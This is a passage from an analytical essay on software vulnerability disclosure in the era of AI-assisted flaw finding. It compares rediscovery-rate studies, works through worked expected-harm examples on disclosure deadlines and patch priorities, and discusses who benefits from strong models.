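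*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a much larger study, found that more than one person or organisation had reported 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%), nearly all of high or critical severity. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure was based on two of 57 flaws, and the project's records were incomplete. The records list one finder for Heartbleed, although two teams discovered it within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years.

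At the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, started from flaws that people had kept secret. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. The answer depended greatly on how long they waited:

| Study | Flaws | Share that others also found |
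|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | 7.7% before the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7%, mostly before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | one group's secret flaws | 0.87% within 90 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | the same group's flaws | 5.76% within a year |
| Ablon and Bogart | the same group's flaws | 40% over 14 years |

The differences arise partly because the groups searched in different ways. Many honest finders examine the same popular programs with similar tools, so they often report the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that exploit developers look for different flaws and more often search by hand. In their data, exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before their flaws became public, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

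The rule depends on how often attackers find a flaw that an honest researcher has already found, but none of these studies measured this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND counted flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the same flaw and also keep it secret.

RAND's percentage can't be reversed, because researchers and attackers may have found different numbers of flaws. Suppose researchers find 1,000 flaws, attackers find 100, and ten flaws are on both lists. Researchers have then found 10% of the attackers' flaws, while attackers have found 1% of the researchers'. As AI helps researchers find more flaws, the share that attackers have also found could stay low even while attackers lose more of their secret flaws.

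The period matters as much as the percentage. At RAND's one-year rate, Rescorla's rule would favour publication only if private harm were more than 16 times public harm. At the 14-year rate, one and a half times would be enough. A researcher deciding whether to report a flaw at all should use the longer period, because attackers can find an unreported flaw for as long as people use the software. The shorter period suits a decision about whether to wait another month.

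All of these figures predate the use of AI to search for flaws, and rediscovery is probably more common now. Ozment listed shared tools as one reason people find the same flaws, and many people now use the same few models. In AISLE's benchmark, the best public model found about two-thirds of the flaws that the company's own system had found. The public model had help in choosing files, but its result is still a good reason not to rely on RAND's rediscovery figure of less than 1% in 90 days.

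### What the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger add

The duplicates that VulnCheck counted in the ledger are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they aren't newer evidence of independent discovery. Treating them as rediscoveries would repeat a mistake that Herr and colleagues had to correct. The first version of their study counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had filed against its own reports, or that one person had submitted twice. Removing such cases and adding newly accessible records lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

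The duplicates show that Anthropic's models often find the same flaw more than once. An attacker who ran a similar model on the same code might well find it too. However, the models may have reached one flaw by two routes during a single scan, which would reveal little about what an attacker would find. Anthropic also seems to have checked for duplicates in bulk, so the dates it marked them don't show how quickly flaws are found again.

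The share of Anthropic's findings that an outsider reported first would be a more useful number. Garrity's count of 18 findings that maintainers had already patched is only partial evidence, because he could see only findings whose details were public. Anthropic could work out the full share, which would be a better basis for setting disclosure deadlines than anything now available.

### The long run and the short run

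deSouza and Anthropic both expect AI to make software safer eventually but more dangerous first. Their long-run argument is that makers will use AI to catch flaws before release. Google's Big Sleep did this with its first SQLite flaw in 2024. A flaw that never reaches users gives attackers nothing to exploit and no patch to study, so finding it has almost no cost in added risk.

The short-run danger comes from software that people already use. deSouza calls the transition a "critical window of risk", in which makers harden old programs while attackers search them. He thinks the main problem will be the number of exploits that organisations face at once. Neither he nor Anthropic estimates how long this period will last. For some software it will never end, because the maker no longer maintains the program and nobody will ever issue a patch. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such software "immortal".

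Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made a more general version of this argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They used simple mathematical models to study what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. For software flaws, they found that more effort on both sides favours attackers at first, then defenders once the effort is large enough.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw that they have found and defenders have not fixed:

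| Share each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers more to use. Once both can find nearly all the flaws, defenders will already have fixed almost everything attackers discover, but only if they fix what they find. If defenders fix only half, attackers keep gaining however good the tools become.

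Real software is messier, because developers add new flaws, and attackers and defenders don't improve at the same speed. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as Miller suspected, defenders also do better than the table implies at every level where they fix everything. Even so, the optimistic forecast that better search will help defenders in the end depends on repairs keeping up with it, and in open-source software repairs are still falling behind.

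### How fast to report, and how long to wait

A private report to the maker adds little risk, because attackers normally learn nothing until the patch appears. The finder should therefore usually report a confirmed flaw quickly. But when a project already has more reports than it can handle, another one won't start a repair any sooner and may distract from a worse flaw. The finder can then send the dangerous flaws first and hold back the minor ones.

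Deciding how long to keep a flaw private is harder when the maker hasn't fixed it. In the invented clinics example, without AI, say the maker needs one more month to finish the patch. If the researcher publishes today, all of the clinics are exposed, and a 50% chance of an attack that reaches 300 of them means an expected harm of 150 clinics. If she waits, attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. If they don't, she can publish with a patch, and the expected harm is 40 clinics.

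If the chance that attackers find the flaw that month is 1%, waiting would lead to about 43 hacked clinics on average. If AI raises the chance to 20%, the figure rises to 92, still below the 150 expected from immediate publication. Publishing immediately would be the better choice only if the chance were above roughly 42%. An early warning might let some clinics switch off online booking, which would lower that threshold. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a good reason for makers to hurry, but it seldom justifies publishing while they are making real progress on a fix.

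A deadline also pressures makers who would otherwise do nothing. Ozment describes research by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication led makers to release patches sooner and made them more likely to release one at all, but also increased attacks. In their mathematical model, the best deadline was shorter than makers would choose. Ozment objects that Arora and colleagues did not weigh the harm from early publication against the risk that attackers would rediscover the flaw.

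He also cites a model by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software. This supports a short default deadline with extensions for difficult repairs, which is roughly what Anthropic plans for 2027. It also implies that a threat works better on a company that has put off a repair than on a volunteer with no spare time. An offer to write the patch is likely to achieve more with the volunteer.

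### Which flaws to fix first

Makers can use the first half of the rule to decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose one flaw would let attackers rob 400 clinics but is so obscure that they have a 5% chance of finding it. Another would let them rob only 100 clinics, but they have a 40% chance of finding it. On average, attackers would rob 20 clinics if the maker left the first flaw unfixed and 40 if it left the second. The maker should therefore fix the less severe flaw first if the repairs take equally long.

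There is some evidence that less severe flaws are easier to find. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two levels of severity. To test how easy a particular flaw is to find, a software maker could run a few cheap public models on the code. If the models find the flaw without hints, attackers probably can too.

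Organisations that install patches face a different decision, because attackers already know about the flaw by then. deSouza advises them to start with internet-facing systems, critical infrastructure, and the flaws attackers are most likely to use. He also recommends approving temporary measures in advance, such as cutting off public access, so that staff don't have to argue about them once attackers are exploiting a flaw.

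Faster patching reduces harm only if people can trust the updates. deSouza warns that attackers also tamper with the code libraries that companies build into their products, which creates a conflict between updating at once and staying with a version known to be safe. An organisation that installs every update within minutes could install a malicious one.

### Whom to give strong models

The same reasoning suggests giving strong models first to those who can fix the flaws they find and get the patches installed for many people. A company that maintains a widely used browser can search its own code, fix what it finds and update most users automatically. A group that can find flaws but not repair them mainly adds to other people's repair backlog, and attackers can study every patch that eventually comes out.

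This favours large organisations, which already have the most resources. Anthropic started Project Glasswing with them because repairs to their code also protect the many organisations that depend on it. That argument is sound for software those companies control, but weaker for open-source libraries, where a strong model might prevent more harm by writing and testing patches than by producing more reports.

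Organisations that don't write software can also benefit from AI, mainly from uses other than finding flaws. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The attack relied on deception, so no patch would have prevented it. A hospital might also get more from a model that monitors for unusual activity than from one that searches code the hospital can't change.

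### Who gains and who loses

The rule adds up harm across everyone, so publication can be right overall and still leave some people worse off. In the last row of the clinics table, publishing cuts expected thefts from 120 to 54. Suppose 900 clinics install the patch in time and 100 do not. The risk of theft falls from 12% to almost zero for each of the 900, but rises to 54% for each of the other 100, because attackers now know about the flaw and have fewer clinics to choose from.

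A well-resourced company usually benefits overall from AI discovery of flaws, because it can find and fix its own without waiting for anyone else. It may still depend on open-source libraries whose maintainers are far behind on fixes, so helping them is in its own interest.

A volunteer project benefits from reports that it can keep up with, but it is worse off if a deadline passes and the finder publishes a flaw that nobody has fixed. Its users are then as exposed as they would be to a zero-day, except that any attacker can read about the flaw. The people harmed may never have heard of the project, because its code is inside products they bought from somebody else.

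**A hospital with old equipment** is the most likely to end up worse off. It may have scanners or monitors that only the manufacturer can update, or whose manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. Publishing a flaw gives attackers the details but helps the hospital only by warning it. If the hospital can't act on the warning, it is in the same position as the 100 clinics for as long as it uses the machine.

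The hospital can still make the machine harder to reach. deSouza recommends a separate process for medical devices, in which staff work with the manufacturer and use other protections where patching isn't feasible. For networks in general, he advises dividing them so that an intruder on one device can't easily reach the rest, and investigating any internal equipment that unexpectedly tries to contact outside systems. He also suggests backup systems built on different technology for the most important work. These measures protect against secret flaws as well as published ones. A hospital with limited money would probably prevent more harm by isolating or replacing its oldest machines than by paying for a strong model to find more flaws in them.
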